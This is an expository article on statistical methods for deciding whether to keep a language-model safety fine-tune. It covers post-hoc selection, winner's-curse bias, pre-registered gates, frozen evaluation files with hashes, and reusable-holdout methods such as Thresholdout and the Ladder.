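# Deciding whether to keep a safety fine-tune: pre-registered gates, frozen evaluation files and post-hoc selection

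## The decision to keep or reject a safety fine-tune, and how it goes wrong

A safety fine-tune is further training meant to make an existing language model behave more safely. Usually the aim is for the model to refuse requests it used to answer, such as requests for help with fraud or weapons. Many teams do this by training a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter, a small add-on set of weights. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) describes how training freezes the original weight matrix W and learns two smaller matrices, B and A, whose product acts as a correction to W. Since the original weights never change, a team can go back to the old model by removing the adapter.

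Someone has to decide from test results whether to keep the fine-tuned model. The people who decide can bias the decision, even unintentionally, by choosing the test, the pass mark or the version of the model after seeing the results. Some researchers would guard against this by fixing the rule in advance. Others rely on statistical tests and fresh data to control the error, and still others want to keep expert judgement in the decision.

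### What the team compares

The *incumbent* is the version now in use, and the *candidate* is the newly trained version that may replace it. The team gives both the same prompts, so that neither is tested on easier ones, and a *judge* labels each answer as safe, unsafe or a refusal. The judge is either a trained classifier or another language model with written instructions.

If a team tested only harmful requests, a model that refused everything would score perfectly. So the team also needs harmless prompts that look harmful, such as a question about how to kill a frozen process on a computer. Refusing such prompts is called *over-refusal*. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained a LoRA adapter on Qwen3-8B, a small model, to refuse political manipulation, and got what they call "a blunt refusal machine rather than a safer model". After four passes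 through the training data, the average share of unsafe answers on three general benchmarks fell from 26.26% to 0.14%, but refusals on XSTest's 250 safe prompts with alarming words or topics rose from 2% to 74%.

The decision can go wrong in two ways. The team may keep a candidate that is no better than the incumbent, or worse, which is called *false acceptance*. Users then get a model that everyone wrongly believes is safer, and the next candidate only has to beat that model. The team may also reject a candidate that is better. This error affects safety too, because the incumbent goes on answering harmful requests that the candidate would have refused. For a test of a given size, a stricter rule makes false acceptance rarer but causes the team to reject better candidates more often. A larger test can reduce both errors.

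### An invented example

The numbers in this example are made up. A team gives the incumbent model and the candidate the same 400 harmful prompts and 400 harmless but sensitive prompts, and collects one answer to each prompt from each model. The incumbent complies with 48 of the harmful prompts and the candidate with 28. The candidate fixes 30 of the incumbent's failures but fails on 10 prompts that the incumbent handled properly. On the harmless prompts, wrongful refusals rise from 20 to 30, with 18 new ones and 8 fixed.

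| Invented data | Complies with a harmful prompt | Refuses a harmless prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Both models | 18 | 12 |
| Incumbent only | 30 | 8 |
| Candidate only | 10 | 18 |
| Neither model | 342 | 362 |
| Incumbent, total | 48 of 400 (12%) | 20 of 400 (5%) |
| Candidate, total | 28 of 400 (7%) | 30 of 400 (7.5%) |

A prompt on which the two models get different verdicts is a *discordant pair*. There are 40 among the harmful prompts and 26 among the harmless ones. Only these 66 pairs provide evidence about which model is better, because both models got the same verdict on each of the other 734 prompts. The totals don't show how many verdicts changed. A candidate that fixed 20 prompts and broke none would also have reduced failures from 48 to 28, and most teams would be happier with it.

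A team can decide in advance whether a five-point gain in safety is worth two and a half points of over-refusal by writing a *gate*, a pass-or-fail condition that the candidate must meet. A gate might require a minimum gain on the harmful prompts and set a *non-inferiority margin* for the harmless ones, which is the largest loss allowed on a secondary measure. *Pre-registration* means recording the hypotheses, tests and decision rule, with a timestamp, before anyone sees the results they govern. A *frozen evaluation file* is a test set whose prompts, splits and scoring the team fixes before testing the candidate. The team usually stores a hash with it, a short string computed from the file that changes if anyone edits the file. An *amendment* is a recorded change to the protocol, and a *deviation* is anything the team did that departed from it.

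Researchers already use some of these practices on safety updates. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports registered predictions about how LoRA safety training would affect a detector attached to the model. It scores them on a fixed split and marks several as not supported. Even though the evaluation files were frozen, one of the two safety training sets contained items from them.

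### The choices open to the team

Every count in the table depends on choices that the team could reasonably have made differently. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, called such choices *researcher degrees of freedom*. A safety fine-tune has at least eight: the seed, the checkpoint, the judge, the decoding settings, the subset of prompts, the metric, the threshold and when to stop.

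The seed is the number that fixes the random parts of training, such as the order of the examples. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained a small Llama model on the same data with five different seeds. After four epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data), the share of 440 unsafe requests that the model fulfilled was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. These were ordinary fine-tunes on general instructions, which made the models less safe, so the figures indicate how much results can vary between seeds but don't measure that variation for safety training. López-Ávila and colleagues compared two seeds on safety recipes. Unsafe-answer rates differed by at most 2.3 points, but over-refusal on XSTest differed by as much as 8 points, which is more than the entire 2.5-point increase in over-refusal in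 the invented example.

A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training. López-Ávila and colleagues saved one after each epoch, up to twelve per run, and found that later checkpoints could refuse fewer harmless prompts but give more unsafe answers. They advise choosing the stopping point from this measured trade-off. That is sensible advice for building a model, but reporting the scores used to make the choice as if they were a fresh measurement is a problem. Their main comparisons largely avoid this because they use the same epoch for every run wherever possible.

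The wording of a judge model's instructions can substantially change a safety score. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) took six models' answers to 400 requests from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, and had a single judge model label them under twelve differently worded instructions that used the same definition of harm. The measured harmful rate of one model, DeepSeek V3, ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the wording. Zhang had no human labels to compare against, so the results don't show which wording is right.

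Some of that cancels when the same judge labels both the incumbent and the candidate, since a strict judge is strict with both. But the wording can still change which model looks safer. Under one wording, GLM-5 looked less safe than Claude Sonnet 4-6 (7.9% harmful answers against 5.8%), and under another it looked safer (15.0% against 16.8%). Zhang found that clear differences between models held under rewording but small ones often reversed, and a fine-tune is often close to the model it came from. Evaluators can also change the judge model. *ShallowDefend* (2026) compared several judges answer by answer, found them only moderately correlated, and warns that an improvement under one judge may not hold under another.

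The decoding settings, which control how the model picks its words, also affect the labels. The main one is temperature. At zero the model always takes the most likely next word, and higher values make the choice more random. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, ran 876 harmful prompts through four models at four temperatures with five sampling seeds each. Between 18% and 28% of the prompts, depending on the model, changed label at least once across the twenty runs. Even at temperature zero, 5% to 12% did, partly because of small numerical differences in the hardware and partly because of the judge. So some of the 40 discordant pairs in the invented example would probably turn up if the team compared two runs of the incumbent.

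Copyright requests make up 100 of the 400 in HarmBench, and it is hard to decide whether they should count. Zhang found that rewording the judge's instructions changed their harmful rate by 39.6 points but left the rate for harassment requests unchanged. Larsen also found copyright requests far less stable than any other kind. A team could argue either way about whether reproducing song lyrics is unsafe, and its choice affects a quarter of the test.

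The metric leaves just as much room for post-hoc choice. Larsen used three labels, with "partial" for answers that give limited information and a warning. When a Llama 70B judge labelled the answers of Llama 3.1 8B, 5.9% were full compliance and 10.9% were partial. The failure rate is then 5.9% or 16.8%, depending on whether partial answers count as failures. A team might also count unsafe content on one occasion and missing refusals on another. These measures differ because a model can answer a bad request with something harmless. The script that López-Ávila and colleagues used averages whichever benchmark scores are present, so a missing file can change what the average means. They warn readers to compare only rows with the same components.

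The choice of threshold can change the decision even when no measurement is in doubt. In the invented example, a margin of two points on over-refusal rejects the candidate and a margin of three accepts it, and either would have seemed reasonable before the results came in. Finally, the team can choose when to stop, either by training another candidate after a disappointing one or by adding test prompts until the result looks settled.

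### How the choices add up

*Post-hoc selection* is choosing the version, metric, subset or threshold after seeing which choice gives the wanted result. In an idealised case, the candidate is no better than the incumbent, and each of k independent tests has a 5% chance of passing it anyway. All k tests correctly reject it with probability 0.95ᵏ, so the chance of at least one false pass is 1 − 0.95ᵏ, which is 40% for ten tests and 64% for twenty.

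It is easy to exceed twenty looks, since three seeds, twelve checkpoints and two judges already make 72 combinations. These combinations are far from independent because they share prompts and training data, among other things. The true chance of a false pass is therefore lower than the formula gives, by an amount that depends on how much the looks overlap.

Simmons and colleagues simulated the overlapping case for psychology experiments. They drew 15,000 random samples, with every observation from the same normal distribution, so there was no real effect to find. The basic design had two groups of 20 observations each. They then allowed themselves some common freedoms and counted how often at least one analysis was significant at the 5% level. The middle column below gives a rough analogy for a safety fine-tune, which was not part of the simulation.

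| Freedom in the simulation | Rough counterpart | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Two correlated outcome measures, or their average | Two safety metrics, or their average | 9.5% |
| Ten more observations per group if the first test fails | More prompts after a disappointing result | 7.7% |
| Adjusting for gender, or for its interaction with the treatment | Adjusting for the type of prompt | 11.7% |
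| Reporting any two of three conditions, or all three | Comparing any two of three training lengths, or all three | 12.6% |
| All four together | | 60.7% |

Three independent tests would produce a false positive 14.3% of the time. The first row also involves three tests, but the measures are correlated, so the rate falls to 9.5%, still nearly double the nominal rate. Frequent peeking raises the rate above the figure in the second row. Starting with 10 observations per group and testing again after each new one, up to 50, gave a false positive 22% of the time.

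A test with 400 prompts gives smaller false gains than one with groups of 20, but it produces false passes about as often. A 5% test has a 5% error rate at any sample size, and the freedoms multiply that rate in much the same way.

Simmons and colleagues also did it with real people. They reported, truthfully, that 20 students were nearly a year and a half younger after listening to "When I'm Sixty-Four" than after a control song (p = .040). Their short report left out that 34 students had taken part, that some had heard a third song, and that the researchers had checked for significance after about every ten participants. It also left out that the effect depended on adjusting for the age of each student's father, without which the p-value was .33.

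Bell and Kampman (2021), in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, think these problems carry over to machine learning. They count trying various ideas against a benchmark and publishing only the most promising as the same error, and they make the same complaint about searching through training settings until the wanted result appears. They also note that the analogy is limited because machine learning is mostly an applied field. For a keep-or-reject decision, this makes the problem more pressing, if anything, because users get the false positive as a working model.

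### Why the best checkpoint looks better than it is

Post-hoc selection also inflates the measured gain. When a team chooses an option because it scored best, that score tends to overstate how good the option is. This bias is called the *winner's curse*, and it occurs even if everyone is honest and no one runs a significance test.

Suppose a team tests 16 checkpoints on 400 prompts each, and all of them truly comply with harmful requests 12% of the time, like the incumbent in the invented example. The standard error of each measured rate is √(0.12 × 0.88 / 400), or 1.62 percentage points. If the 16 errors are independent and roughly normal, the lowest measured rate will on average be 1.77 standard errors, or 2.9 points, below the true rate. The team would see a checkpoint that appears to comply about 9.1% of the time but is no safer than the other fifteen or the incumbent. This apparent improvement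 is more than half of the five-point gain in the example.

In practice the team would test all 16 checkpoints on the same 400 prompts, which makes the bias smaller. If the sample contains unusually hard prompts, all the checkpoints look worse together. This shared error doesn't affect which one ranks first, so the bias comes only from the error specific to each checkpoint. If the errors of every pair of checkpoints have correlation ρ, the bias is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.5 would reduce it from 2.9 points to about 2.0. Checkpoints from one run are very similar, so their correlation may well be higher. Checkpoints from different seeds or recipes would have less in common.

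When checkpoints really differ, picking the one with the highest score is on average better than picking blindly. But that score shouldn't be reported as the checkpoint's true score, because selection biases it upward. Teams therefore distinguish between a *selection set*, the items they use to choose between versions, and a *held-out set*, items they never use for choosing. The bias can be large when the selection set is small. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured a bias of 13 to 20 points with 16 selection items.

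### Picking without noticing

Honest teams can go wrong this way too. Simmons and colleagues attribute the problem to real ambiguity about how to analyse the data, combined with a wish for a particular answer, and not to malicious intent.

Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argue that a test's 5% error rate can fail to hold even when a researcher runs only one analysis. They write a test as T(y; φ), where y is the data and φ stands for all the choices about what to exclude, how to code it and which comparison to make. A researcher who fishes tries many values of φ and reports the best, while one who pre-registers fixes φ before seeing y. They think an intermediate case, T(y; φ(y)), is common, in which the researcher runs a single test but would have run a different one had the data come out differently. Every choice may be reasonable, but the 5% error rate still fails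 to hold because it describes the whole procedure over repeated samples, including the tests the researcher would have run on different data.

Suppose that in the invented example, six of the ten newly broken prompts asked for song lyrics. Someone on the team points out that lyrics are a copyright matter, which was hardly what the fine-tune was for. The others agree, so the team drops the copyright prompts and runs the comparison once. The team didn't try several comparisons to find a favorable one, but it might have kept the copyright prompts if the lyrics requests had been among the 30 prompts that the candidate fixed.

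Gelman and Loken regret the spread of words like "fishing" and "p-hacking" because researchers who tried only one analysis conclude that the warning is meant for other people. When critics raised the issue about some of the papers Gelman and Loken discuss, the researchers replied that they had picked only one analysis for the data they saw, never that they had chosen every detail ahead of time. This reply does not meet the objection, because their choice of analysis could still have depended on the data.

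How much this matters depends on the size of the effect. Gelman and Loken concede that it would not be a huge problem with large real differences, large samples and little measurement error. A lucky seed could not explain a fall from 26.26% unsafe answers to 0.14%, because changing the seed moved that rate by 2.3 points at most. But best-of-16 selection alone could account for more than half of a fall from 12% to 7%, and a convenient choice of judge or prompts might account for the rest.

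## The case for fixing the rule before the results are seen

A team can pick a lucky checkpoint or a convenient judge only if it chooses after seeing the scores. The obvious remedy is to choose earlier. The team writes down what would count as success, locks the document, runs the test and then follows the document, even if the result is disappointing.

### A test that the candidate could fail

Passing a test is good evidence that a candidate is better than the incumbent only if a candidate that is no better would probably have failed. Philosophers of science call such a test *severe*. Let q be the chance that a better candidate passes, and f the chance that a candidate no better than the incumbent passes. A pass multiplies the odds that the candidate is better by q/f. If q = 0.8 and f = 0.05, the ratio is 16, so a pass raises the probability that the candidate is better from 50% to 94%.

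Now suppose the team chooses its analysis after seeing the results. In a simulation by Simmons and colleagues, combining four common kinds of flexibility raised the false-positive rate from 5% to 60.7%. Use that rate for f, the chance that a bad candidate passes. Flexibility also helps good candidates, so suppose q, their chance of passing, rises to 0.95. The ratio of q to f is then about 1.6, and a pass raises the probability that the candidate is good from 50% to only 61%. With enough flexibility, a team can write a rule that any candidate passes. Both q and f are then 1, and a pass provides no information about whether the candidate is good.

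*Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) illustrates the temptation to choose a favourable measure after seeing the results. The study tested whether language models used as measuring instruments gave the same results on a repeat run. They failed the threshold the researchers had fixed in advance, with 22 repeats drifting from the original. The researchers could have reported agreement in 95 cases out of 100 by comparing only the top-ranked answers, or 98.6% agreement by using a pairwise comparison. Either figure sounds like a success, but the plan had already ruled out using it as the verdict.

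Most people who rely on the decision hear only that the candidate passed. What they should conclude from that depends on what the team would have done with a different result. But someone with access to every prompt, answer and training run could judge the candidate equally well whenever the team wrote its rule, because the timing doesn't change the data.

Writing a rule early doesn't make it strict, either, since a team could register a threshold that almost any model would meet. Seeing a rule go against the people who wrote it is some evidence that it is strict. In *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), a study of damage done by AI agents, the researchers had to demote the finding they most wanted because of a criterion they wrote before they had the data. They take this as the best available evidence that they hadn't designed their other criteria to pass. It's good evidence that this one criterion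 was strict, but weaker evidence about the rest.

### From clinical trials to machine learning

Medicine adopted advance registration first. Since 2005 the leading medical journals have required researchers to register a clinical trial before enrolling patients, which makes it harder to change the main outcome later or leave an unfavourable trial unreported. Psychologists followed in the 2010s, and many of them use websites such as the Open Science Framework (OSF) and AsPredicted, which provide a form for the plan and timestamp it.

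The machine learning conference NeurIPS hosted workshops in 2020 and 2021 at which reviewers accepted papers before the authors ran the experiments. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) offers a lighter template that needs no reviewers. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) argues for registering behavioural experiments that use AI agents as participants.

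### What goes into a locked protocol

Here is what the team in the invented example might write before training anything. The numbers are only placeholders.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | The fine-tune reduces compliance with harmful prompts without a large rise in over-refusal |
| Candidate list | The final checkpoint of each of three training runs |
| Seeds | 1, 2 and 3, with no replacements |
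| Data splits | 400 harmful and 400 harmless prompts for choosing a candidate, and as many again held out |
| Judge | One named model version, with its full instructions and settings |
| Statistic | Difference between candidate and incumbent on the same prompts, with unreadable answers counted as failures |
| Threshold | At least 3 points less compliance and at most 3 points more over-refusal |
| Tie-break | If two candidates tie on the selection set, take the one with less over-refusal |
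| Stopping point | Three runs, then one use of the held-out prompts |
| If nothing passes | Keep the incumbent and record the failure |
| Who decides | Someone outside the training team runs the script and signs the result |

The candidate list can be long, and can even include every checkpoint, provided that the team fixes the list before seeing the results. This is because the held-out prompts give a fresh score for whichever checkpoint the team selects. Problems arise when the team adds runs later. *Located but Not Releasable* (2026) describes a protocol that forbids researchers from adding seeds, lowering thresholds or redefining statistics after seeing data.

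The rule should specify the judge by more than a model's name. *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists* (2026) reports on training a model to judge whether evidence is sufficient. An automatic judge marked 56.2% of the placebo arm's answers correct, while separate model raters that couldn't see the arm labels marked 5.0% correct. The researchers relied on the second set of ratings but hadn't recorded which models produced them, so nobody can repeat the rating exactly.

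A team choosing a stopping point needs to consider how the rule could be evaded. *No Task Fails Every Time* registered a minimum of eight cases for one of its main statistics but ended up with five. The researchers could have added weak models until they reached eight, which would have satisfied the wording of the rule but defeated its purpose. They chose not to, and reported the statistic as descriptive only.

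A protocol should also distinguish a failed candidate from a failed test. If the judge crashes halfway through, the scores can't be used to evaluate the candidate. But if the team hasn't defined a valid run, it can call any disappointing run invalid and try again. The plan in *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026) therefore requires the researchers to check whether the run went as registered before they check whether it met the criteria. It also specifies in advance the sentences they may write under each outcome.

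Different failures may require different actions. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning on existing language models, sets out gates a checkpoint must pass before it becomes the team's model. The team does not promote a checkpoint unless it beats the original on held-out data by more than normal variation. If the test has fewer than 500 items, the team evaluates again, so the 400 harmful prompts in the invented example would be too few. Low entropy, meaning the model's outputs have become less varied, leads to a further test but not to rejection by itself. The guide recommends setting these rules in advance to stop a tired team from shipping a checkpoint that happens to look good on whatever the team last checked.

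Sometimes the right decision is not to train. *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (2026) describes a plan to give a small data-analysis model further training only if the benchmark was stable, the baselines were complete and there were at least 100 verified training examples. The project didn't meet all three conditions, so the team did not train the model further and published the reason.

Who decides, the last entry in the table, matters less than under a looser rule, because the person who signs only has to confirm that the run was valid and that the script applied the written threshold. Even so, it shouldn't be the person who spent a month training the candidate.

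### Hashes and timestamps

A common way to lock the document is to compute its SHA-256 hash, a string of 64 characters. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash, so anyone who has the hash can check whether a file is the one the team hashed.

Even a harmless edit changes a file's hash, so it no longer matches the recorded one. Two of the plans in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) still open with the words "Draft, not frozen" because the researchers deliberately left the files unchanged after hashing them.

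*ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark for changes in a model's persona during long coding sessions, comes with hashes of 15 planning documents. *ContextEcho* notes that these hashes show only that the documents are intact. A hash contains no date, so the evidence that each plan came before its data is the date written at the top of the plan. Two of the 15 plans were still drafts awaiting a signature.

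Dates in a team's own repository aren't much stronger evidence, since standard version-control software lets users set the date of a saved change. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) gives the time of its freeze to the second, but acknowledges that only a private repository records it. Its analysis also stops if any locked file has changed, which is a useful safeguard against accidents.

A team can also record which version of its rules a run used. In *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026), the researchers saved their decision rules and started one of the main runs 18 seconds later. The run's log contains the identifier of the saved version and a flag showing that no file had unsaved changes. This is good evidence that the run used those rules, though it doesn't rule out an earlier run.

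Hashing also lets a team commit to something without revealing it. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026) did this in two of its three studies, committing to secret random seeds before contacting the model and revealing them afterwards. A safety team with a file of harmful prompts that it doesn't want to publish could publish the file's hash first and show the file to an auditor later.

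### Three strengths of commitment

A team can keep the hash in its own repository, deposit the plan with an outside registry, or submit it as a *registered report*, which journal reviewers assess before the data exist.

| What an outsider can establish | Hash in own repository | Outside registry | Registered report |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plan matches the locked version | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The plan existed on the stated date | No, unless someone outside had the hash by then | Yes | Yes |
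| The team had no rival plan | No | No | No, but reviewers approved this one |
| The test had not already been run | No | No | No, though reviewers can ask for safeguards |
| An expert found the plan sensible | No | No | Yes |
| A failure will appear in print | No | No | Usually |

The third row shows the main weakness of a private hash. Suppose a team writes ten plans with different judges and thresholds, hashes all of them, and later shows only the one that its candidate passed. The hash will match, because it only verifies that one file. If the plans were independent 5% tests, a useless candidate would again have a 40% chance of passing at least one.

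A registry doesn't fully solve this, since researchers can file several plans and keep them private, but it does supply a date that the team can't alter. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) registered its study with the OSF before generating any of the answers it reports, and it also published file hashes. A registered plan also gives readers something to compare with the published analysis. The registered plan for the first hypothesis in *IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark of harmful omissions in medical answers, excluded empty outputs, but the published analysis scored them as severe omissions. The paper discloses that under the registered analysis five of six models pass the test and GPT-5.2 does not (p = 0.08).

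The problem in the fourth row, registering a plan after seeing the results, is bigger for a fine-tune than for a clinical trial. A drug trial is slow and hard to hide, but a team can quickly put 800 prompts through a model, look at the scores, and only then register a plan to do so. *Stand-In Effects and Pooling Amplification* (2026) addresses part of this by logging every access to real outcome data, although readers still have to trust the log. It would be safer to let someone else hold the test prompts until the team has registered. Organisers of machine learning competitions do something similar when they keep the test answers secret.

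Registered reports offer the most protection, because reviewers can reject a weak threshold before it is used. They are also the slowest option and need qualified reviewers, as Hofman and colleagues point out. *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, a forum post, proposes an AI safety registry linked to a journal that would guarantee publication whatever the result. A company with a release date is unlikely to wait for a journal, but it could get part of the benefit by asking people outside the training team to review the plan and keep the only copy of the held-out prompts.

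### A case in which no rule passed

Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026), in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, locked their acceptance gates and then found that nothing passed. Their paper is about saving computation, not safety training. Reasoning models can write thousands of tokens (word fragments) before answering. One way to shorten this is to ask the model repeatedly for its current answer and stop it once recent answers agree. The researchers listed 3,520 versions of this stopping rule, which differed in details such as how many answers had to agree and how often to ask.

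They replayed every rule on saved reasoning from two models, three mathematics benchmarks and three seeds, or 18 combinations. Each gate had three conditions.

| Gate | Largest loss of accuracy | Smallest saving of tokens | Share of combinations that must save tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 1.0 point | 10% | 80% |
| Balanced | 2.0 points | 20% | 80% |
| Token-efficient | 3.5 points | 30% | 70% |

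They divided the problems into training, development and test sets, and applied the gates on the development set. They committed not to look at the test set or at two reserved models while selecting a rule. They also committed not to relax a gate and, if nothing passed one, to report that as the finding. Finally, they committed to hashing the set of rules before any test evaluation.

None of the 3,520 rules passed any of the three gates. Only 40 lost no more than one point of accuracy, and the best of those saved 0.2% of the tokens. The least damaging rule that saved 10% lowered accuracy by 2.66 points.

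A team that chose its criteria after seeing the results could have reported a success in two ways. It could have reported only the training set, where 478 rules passed the conservative gate. It could also have changed the weighting and the minimum saving. The protocol gave each of the 18 combinations equal weight, but giving each problem equal weight is just as easy to defend. With that weighting, the best rule within the one-point limit would have saved 9.13%, so lowering the minimum saving to 9% would have given the team a rule that met both numerical limits.

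If no method could have passed, the gates would have been as uninformative as gates that everything passes. For comparison, Mo and colleagues put a different method, DEER, through the same process. It stops when the model is confident enough in a trial answer, and it cleared all three gates. At the conservative one it lost 0.33 points of accuracy and saved 28.2% of the tokens. (An appendix states that the conservative gate was empty for DEER as well, which contradicts the reported results.)

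The researchers "preregistered" the protocol only by hashing it in their own repository, not by depositing it with a registry. They were also arguing that agreement between answers is a poor signal, so strict gates favored their argument. DEER's success makes it less likely that they set the gates unreasonably high, but the private hash can't rule that out.

The development set may also have rejected too many rules, since some combinations had only six or eight problems. Of the 478 rules that passed on the training set, 364 also passed on the test set. Mo and colleagues reply that a held-out set exists to reject rules that did well only on the data used to find them, and that nobody could have selected these 364 from the development results. They are right about the procedure, but that doesn't show that all 364 rules were bad.

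### What happened when researchers tried to write a plan

The template that Hofman and colleagues published in 2023 has two phases. In the first, before any training, the researcher states the question, the data, the metrics and the baselines. The researcher then trains and validates models with as much trial and error as they like. In the second phase, before using the test data, the researcher records the final model, its seed and settings, any earlier access to the test data, and any changes to the first-phase answers. A safety team could follow the same two phases, completing the second once it has chosen a checkpoint.

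Hofman and colleagues tried the template on six PhD students working on machine learning. Each had 90 minutes to predict depression in teenagers from survey answers. Beforehand, the students received a copy of the training data with the outcomes shuffled, so they could examine each variable without learning which answers predicted depression.

Most students found the first form easy to fill in, but several had trouble being exact. One wanted to register two different versions of the problem. Others were unsure how to fill in missing values, or forgot to specify how they would average a metric across categories. The researchers had to remind several to commit before training began. One student registered a plan to replace missing values with the mean, later preferred the most common value, but kept to the mean because of the plan. Another noticed only at the second form that they had never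 set a random seed.

At the end, the researchers asked the six students what they would do if the test score came out lower than expected. Three said they would keep to the plan. The other three described changing the model and going back to the test data, even though they had just spent over an hour with a protocol designed to prevent that. Two students wanted to be able to keep updating their registration. There are legitimate ways to change a plan, but a plan changed to fit the results gives no protection.

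The study had six participants and no comparison group, and two of its authors ran the sessions and gave reminders, so it can't show that registration makes results less biased. It does suggest that writing an exact enough plan takes practice, and that people won't learn from a form alone why they can use the test data only once. One student noted that a researcher could register a plan and depart from it without anyone noticing. Hofman and colleagues also concede that registration doesn't fix a poor metric or unrepresentative data, and critics in language research make this point much more forcefully.

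### No registered rule for a safety fine-tune

No published safety fine-tuning study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have registered its rule for keeping or rejecting the new model, though several studies come close. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) is a pre-registered study of how much ability a model loses during training on human preferences, with a threshold fixed in advance. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* involves safety fine-tunes, but its registered predictions are about a detector attached to the model. Gringras, in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, registered hypotheses for a safety evaluation of six leading models without further training.

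The closest thing to a registered keep-or-reject rule comes from code repair. *Form, Not Content?* (2026) set two conditions for promoting its fine-tuned weights. They had to beat each of two comparison versions by a net four or more of 40 test units, and on 12 control units they could do worse than one of those versions by at most two. A safety team could use nearly the same structure, with harmful prompts for the first condition and harmless prompts for the second. Some developers may already use such rules internally, but outsiders can't check whether an unpublished rule came before the results.

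## The case for statistical acceptance tests and fresh data

A team can follow its protocol exactly and still get a misleading score if it reuses its test prompts. Suppose it rejects its first candidate, as the locked rule requires, and trains another. It writes and locks a new protocol but runs the same 400 harmful prompts again, because writing and checking 400 new ones is slow. By the tenth candidate, the team has seen nine sets of scores from those prompts and has used what it learned about which changes to the training data lowered the failure rate. The score therefore no longer shows how the candidate would do on prompts the team has never used.

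Some statisticians and computer scientists conclude that good intentions are the wrong safeguard, and that the test itself should limit the error.

### Why reuse breaks the usual guarantee

If the team fixes its list of candidates in advance, it can test many of them on one set of prompts with little loss of precision. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average over n random items is likely to be from its true value. Summing the error probabilities for k candidates shows that the chance of any measured rate being off by more than ε is at most 2k·exp(−2ε²n). With 400 prompts and 95% confidence, one candidate's measured rate is within 6.8 points of its true rate. For 20 candidates, the margin is 9.1 points, only about a third wider, because it depends on k only through the logarithm of k.

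This calculation fails once a candidate depends on earlier scores, a situation known as *adaptive data analysis*. Those scores came from the test prompts, so the new candidate depends on the prompts too, and Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies.

The resulting error can be large. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples. Each had 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin flip, so no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%. The analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then built a classifier from a vote of the 500 strongest. It scored over 63% on the held-out data. A safety team does something similar if it tries a dozen additions to its training data, keeps those that improved the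 score on the frozen evaluation file, and trains a final candidate on all of them.

An analyst can get a high score without looking at the data. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on machine learning competitions in which a contestant submits k random lists of answers, keeps those that score better than chance, and submits their majority vote. The false gain grows in proportion to √(k/n), where n is the number of test examples. For candidates fixed in advance, the error grows only as √((log k)/n).

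### Telling the team less

Dwork and colleagues, like Blum and Hardt, restrict what the team learns from each test. Their *reusable holdout* method uses an algorithm called Thresholdout. Thresholdout needs an open set, which the team may study freely, and a holdout, which the team can query only through the algorithm.

1. The team submits a candidate, and the algorithm computes its average score on both sets.
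2. If the scores differ by less than a threshold, such as four points, give or take some random noise, the algorithm returns the open-set score. The team learns only that the two sets roughly agree.
3. If they differ by more, the algorithm returns the holdout score with noise added and takes one unit from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, the algorithm stops answering and the team needs a new holdout.

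The noise keeps any single holdout item from having much effect on the answers, a property called *differential privacy*, so the team can't learn enough about particular items to tailor a candidate to them. Queries on which the two sets agree don't count toward the limit, so the total number of queries can be exponential in the size of the holdout, as long as the number that overfit the open set stays below roughly the square of that size. In the simulation, Thresholdout removed the false 63%. When 20 of the attributes did carry information about the label, the analyst could still find a good classifier.

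The formal guarantee requires far more data than the simulation used. With the constants in the theorem, a team that wants 20 answers within five points of the truth, with 95% confidence, needs about 4.5 million holdout prompts even if its budget is one. Dwork and colleagues say the values in the proof aren't meant for direct use. A team with a few hundred prompts would be relying on the simulation, not the theorem. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) proposes a similar mechanism that covers a wider range of hypotheses and that scientists would use to confirm a finding before publishing it.

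The Ladder is simpler. It stores the best score so far and a margin η, and it reports a new score only if that score beats the old one by more than η. Otherwise it repeats the old score. Suppose the incumbent complies with 12% of harmful prompts and η is one percentage point. The Ladder then reports 12% for a candidate that complies with 11.5%, but 7% for a candidate that complies with 7%.

A failure rate can fall by η at most about 1/η times, so most answers repeat the last one. That leaves few possible sequences of answers, and so few candidates that the team could have built in response to them. Blum and Hardt add up the chances of error over all these candidates and bound the error at order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), compared with √(k/n) for an ordinary leaderboard under attack. They also prove that no method can do better than order √(log k/n). The guarantee is again too weak for a small test.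 With 400 prompts and 20 candidates, their bound allows an error of more than 40 percentage points however the team sets η.

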